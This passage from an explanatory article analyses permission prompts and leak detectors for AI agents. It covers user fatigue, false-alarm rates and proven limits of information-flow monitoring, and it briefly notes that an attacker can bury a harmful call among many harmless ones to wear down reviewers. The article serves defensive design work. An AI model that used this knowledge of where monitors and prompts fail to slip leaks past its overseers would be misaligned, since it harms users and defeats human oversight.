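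Both kinds of error can fall together if a better detector, with a better curve, replaces the current one. Suppose one detector flags any email that contains a passport number, including reminders the user sends to their own address. A second detector also checks the recipient, so it can ignore the reminders and still flag an email to a stranger. The second has a lower *f* and an *s* that is no worse. If it is then set to flag somewhat more of the doubtful emails, it can do better than the first on both measures.

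The user's answer also matters. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analyses similar arrangements on flight decks and in power plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor supports a human one.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls in five sessions of 200, and two of the calls would leak private data. Suppose also that users refuse 17% of leaks among a session's first 50 prompts and 5% after that. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands at these rates early and late in a session.

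Under always-confirm, the user gets 998 unnecessary prompts. A quarter of each session's prompts are among the first 50, so the average refusal rate is 8%. The expected number of missed leaks is therefore 2 × (1 − 0.08) = 1.84.

Adding a detector with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.08 causes about 80 unnecessary prompts. The user gets only about 16 prompts per session, so the refusal rate stays at 17%, and the expected number of missed leaks is 2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) = 1.69.

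| Design | Unnecessary prompts | Missed leaks | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-confirm | 998 | 1.84 | 0 |
| Detector asks the user | 80 | 1.69 | 0 |
| Detector blocks the call | 0 | 0.20 | 80 |

Asking for permission less often reduces both kinds of error here. Unnecessary prompts fall by 92%, but the system stops only about one more leak for every 7,000 calls.

Blocking flagged calls prevents far more leaks than asking the user about them, because users can approve a leak by mistake. But it also stops about 44 harmless calls for every leak. An agent may find another way to do some of that work, and the rest will fail.

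The number of leaks and the length of the sessions in this example are invented. The example also assumes that a leak is equally likely at any point in a session and that people's attention recovers completely between sessions. The refusal rates come from an experiment on dangerous commands, and Anthropic didn't publish a full curve, so the sudden drop after 50 prompts is a simplification.

The detector's rates resemble those Zhong and colleagues reported for RTBAS with the judge screener, although the misses in that test probably weren't leaks. With the denominators estimated earlier, *s* would be about 0.79 and *f* about 0.17. The user would get 166 unnecessary prompts and the system would miss 1.73 leaks, both still fewer than with always-confirm.

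### When always-confirm misses fewer leaks

The detector's advantage depends on people becoming less careful as they answer more prompts. If they stay just as careful, always-confirm misses fewer leaks because it gives them a chance to refuse each leak.

| Refusal rate, first 50 prompts | Refusal rate afterwards | Leaks missed by always-confirm | Leaks missed with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
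| 17% | 5% | 1.84 | 1.69 |
| 17% | 17% | 1.66 | 1.69 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Someone who refuses 90% of leaks regardless of how many prompts they get would miss almost twice as many leaks with the detector as without it. They might still prefer the detector because it saves them 918 unnecessary prompts.

If people refuse 17% of leaks at first, always-confirm misses fewer leaks as long as the later refusal rate stays above about 14.7%. With the original rates of 17% and 5%, it still misses fewer in sessions of up to 58 calls, because nearly all the prompts come before attention drops.

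Improving the detector prevents few additional leaks when people approve most of what it flags. Even a perfect detector would leave 1.66 missed leaks at a refusal rate of 17%. With the original detector, missed leaks would fall to 0.63 if the refusal rate rose to 76%, the rate among Hossain and colleagues' volunteers who saw the consequence of each action. The refusal rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, where harmful requests are rarer.

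Fewer prompts alone may not raise the refusal rate that far, because some prompts omit the data that a call will send. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats human monitoring as a signal-detection task, distinguishes between evidence of a problem being available and a person noticing it.

### How many calls should the detector flag?

Suppose the scores of harmless calls and leaks follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the rates in the worked example. Moving that threshold has these effects:

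| Leaks flagged | Harmless calls flagged | Unnecessary prompts | Missed leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 4 | 1.83 |
| 70% | 1.5% | 15 | 1.76 |
| 90% | 8% | 80 | 1.69 |
| 97% | 21% | 210 | 1.67 |
| 99% | 36% | 359 | 1.74 |
| 100% | 100% | 998 | 1.84 |

If an agent always asks for confirmation, raising the threshold for prompting at first reduces both missed leaks and unnecessary prompts, because the user gets fewer of the prompts late in a session that they answer badly. Once prompts fall to about 50 per session, raising the threshold further still removes prompts but lets more leaks through. Reducing both errors from there requires a better detector or better answers from the user.

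Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found a similar pattern in a simulation of 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes until the number of prompts exceeded a fixed capacity. Its reliability then fell by two percentage points with each further prompt, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 prompts, the share of dangerous actions that got through was lowest, at 42%, when the system asked about 64% of all actions. It was 57% when the system asked about every action.

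Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed decline in attention, which the study did not measure in people. Real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh.

An attacker could exploit the same decline by burying a harmful call among harmless ones. In the worked example, a user's answers get worse after 50 harmless calls under always-confirm. With the detector, this takes about 625 calls, or fewer if the attacker can choose harmless calls that look suspicious.

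### Rare leaks and false alarms

Even with the detector, about 98% of prompts are unnecessary. It flags an average of 1.8 leaks and 79.8 harmless calls, so the share of its prompts that concern a real leak is

*Ls* / (*Ls* + *Hf*) = 1.8 / 81.6 ≈ 2.2%.

Catching more leaks would barely raise the share of prompts that concern real leaks. If the detector caught every leak but still flagged 8% of harmless calls, that share would rise to only 2.4%. For half of the prompts to concern real leaks, the detector could flag at most about one in 550 harmless calls. Even if leaks were ten times as common, about 81% of prompts would still be unnecessary.

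Axelsson worked through a more extreme case, in which a computer system produces a million records a day and two break-ins affect ten records each. Even if a detector catches every break-in, only two-thirds of its alarms are real when it flags one in 100,000 harmless records, and only about 2% are real when it flags one in 1,000.

Axelsson believed that so many false alarms would quickly teach a security officer to ignore all of them. The same could happen with permission prompts, in which case *c* would depend on *f* as well as on the number of prompts. Lowering *f* would then reduce interruptions and make the remaining prompts more believable. The worked example doesn't include this second benefit.

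### Putting a price on attention

A prompt can also cause harm by using up attention that the user needs for the next one. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* describes how each unnecessary interruption leaves less attention for everything else that needs it. A travel tool that asks about every weather search may therefore make an email tool's warning less effective, and the travel tool's developer never sees any resulting leak.

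One answer is to ask only when a prompt is likely to do more good than harm. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013) compares the expected benefit of an alert with the expected cost of interrupting, which depends on what the user is doing at the time. For permission prompts, let *p* be the probability that a call is a leak, *V* the harm the leak would do and *K* the cost of a prompt. Asking is worthwhile if

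*pcV* > *K*.

In the worked example, the detector prompts the user about 267 times for each leak it prevents, and always-confirm prompts 6,250 times. The detector's prompts are therefore worthwhile on average if a leak is more than about 267 times as bad as an interruption. That may be true of a passport number sent to a stranger but not of a shopping list sent to a colleague.

This calculation still treats each prompt separately, which can go wrong when several agents need answers from the same person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study agents that can search for missing information, ask the user for it, or continue with other work. They prove that no policy based only on each task's own state is optimal in general, because the best question to answer next depends on all the others waiting. An alternative that estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other came,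 on average, within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost in 864 synthetic cases.

That model covers clarifying questions and assumes that people always answer correctly, so it can't be used to estimate how many leaks a better schedule would prevent. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a person's accuracy vary with workload. It trains a system to decide when to pass a case to a person, while keeping the number of cases sent to that person within set limits. A permission system could similarly save some of the user's attention for later calls, though it would need a reliable estimate of how quickly that attention declines.

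### What zero errors would require

If an agent attempts both leaks and harmless calls, missing no leaks requires the detector to flag every leak (*s* = 1) and the user to reject every flagged leak (*c* = 1). Avoiding all unnecessary prompts requires the detector to flag no harmless calls (*f* = 0). If the system blocks flagged calls instead of asking the user, *s* = 1 and *f* = 0 are enough.

Blocking the agent from doing anything would also result in no missed leaks and no unnecessary prompts, so a claim to have eliminated both errors means little unless the agent still completes its tasks.

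Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, applies a classical statistical bound to monitors that look for leaks in a single record of an agent's work. Let *TV* be the total variation distance between the records that harmless cases produce and those that leaks produce. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In the notation used here, the bound says that

(1 − *s*) + *f* ≥ 1 − *TV*.

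The detector's two error rates must therefore add up to at least the amount of overlap between leaks and harmless calls. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Ana a contract. In one case Ana is allowed to have it, and in the other the user has privately promised a client not to share it. If the detector receives the same request, file and recipient both times, it has to treat both cases alike. If the overlap is 10%, any detector with the same information, however capable its model, must flag at least 10% of harmless calls to catch every leak, or about 100 of the 998 in the worked example.

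But the bound applies only to a given set of information. If the detector could also read the promise to the client, it could tell the two cases apart. The bound therefore rules out zero errors only for detectors whose information leaves some overlap.

When only the user knows the missing fact, the system has to get it from them, either in advance or through a prompt. A prompt about a truly doubtful disclosure doesn't count as unnecessary, but the system can avoid leaks only if the user answers every such prompt correctly.

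Perfect separation also assumes that each call has a correct answer. Turan had a language model simulate three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. A detector that matched one of these two perfectly would make many errors by the other's standards. A system for many users would have to separate calls according to each user's preferences.

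The other way to bring both errors to zero is to give the agent only tasks that never need a doubtful disclosure. An agent that looks up the weather and has no access to private data can't leak any, so it needs no privacy prompts. Careful planning can reduce the need for doubtful disclosures in some other tasks. For example, Prudentia completed browser tasks without any approvals.

Splitting work between agents can help too, because an agent that never receives sensitive data doesn't pass on a sensitive label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents that shared tasks of up to 20 tool calls. They measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label. This share fell when only a few agents had the sensitive tools, and when agents were linked directly instead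 of passing data through others that didn't need it. Using more agents also lowered the share, but in densely connected groups the number of links to monitor grew roughly with the square of the number of agents.

Sensitive labels still reached some calls, even with direct links wherever a task required them. The simulation had no way to remove labels, so this result doesn't apply to systems that can remove them safely. The simulation also counted labelled calls without testing whether a prompt about each one would have been unnecessary.

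### Impossibility results for information flow

The model above can't show whether perfect separation is possible, because *s* and *f* are inputs to it. Computer scientists have proved some limits for a stricter property called noninterference, which requires that changing a secret never changes what an outsider can observe.

*Transparent IFC Enforcement* (Algehed and Flanagan, 2020) states that no method can detect violations of noninterference precisely, either by analysing a program in advance or by monitoring it as it runs. A tracker that catches every violation must therefore raise some false alarms. In permission design, this would mean a label tracker that misses no flows has to flag some calls that the secret didn't affect.

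But a system can enforce noninterference without first detecting violations. Secure multi-execution runs a program once for each level of secrecy and gives each run only the data allowed at that level. For an agent, one run would generate the flight search without receiving the passport number, so the search couldn't contain it. The method raises no false alarms, and a program that was already safe behaves as before, except in some cases where a run never finishes.

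Algehed and Flanagan prove that, for any method that has these properties and treats the program as a black box, running time grows exponentially with the number of parties that have separate data. With ten parties, the basic method runs the program 1,024 times, once for each possible combination of their data. Their proofs also concern programs that always give the same output for the same input, whereas a language model's output can vary between runs.

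Testing a model from outside can't replace this kind of enforcement. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) proves that no black-box test can soundly certify that a secret has no effect on a system's output, except in trivial cases. However many inputs a tester tries, a system that leaks could give the same outputs as a safe one on all of them, then reveal the secret on the next input.

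Monitoring an agent's messages has a similar limit. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) finds that the exact frequency of each message an agent sends doesn't determine how much private data the agent leaks. For example, an agent that answers "yes" half the time could be choosing at random, or it could be revealing whether each user has a medical condition. To tell the difference, a monitor would need to compare each answer with that user's condition.

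These results limit what a system can infer about a model that has already received a secret. They don't apply in the same way to a system that withholds the secret, as RTBAS does.

Noninterference is also too strict for many useful tasks. If an agent books a flight, the card number has to affect what the airline receives. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that measure how much information an output carries about private data, not just whether it might carry some. With such labels, a system could allow a harmless summary that ordinary tracking would flag. But someone would still have to choose how much information may go out without a prompt, and the right amount would depend on the recipient.
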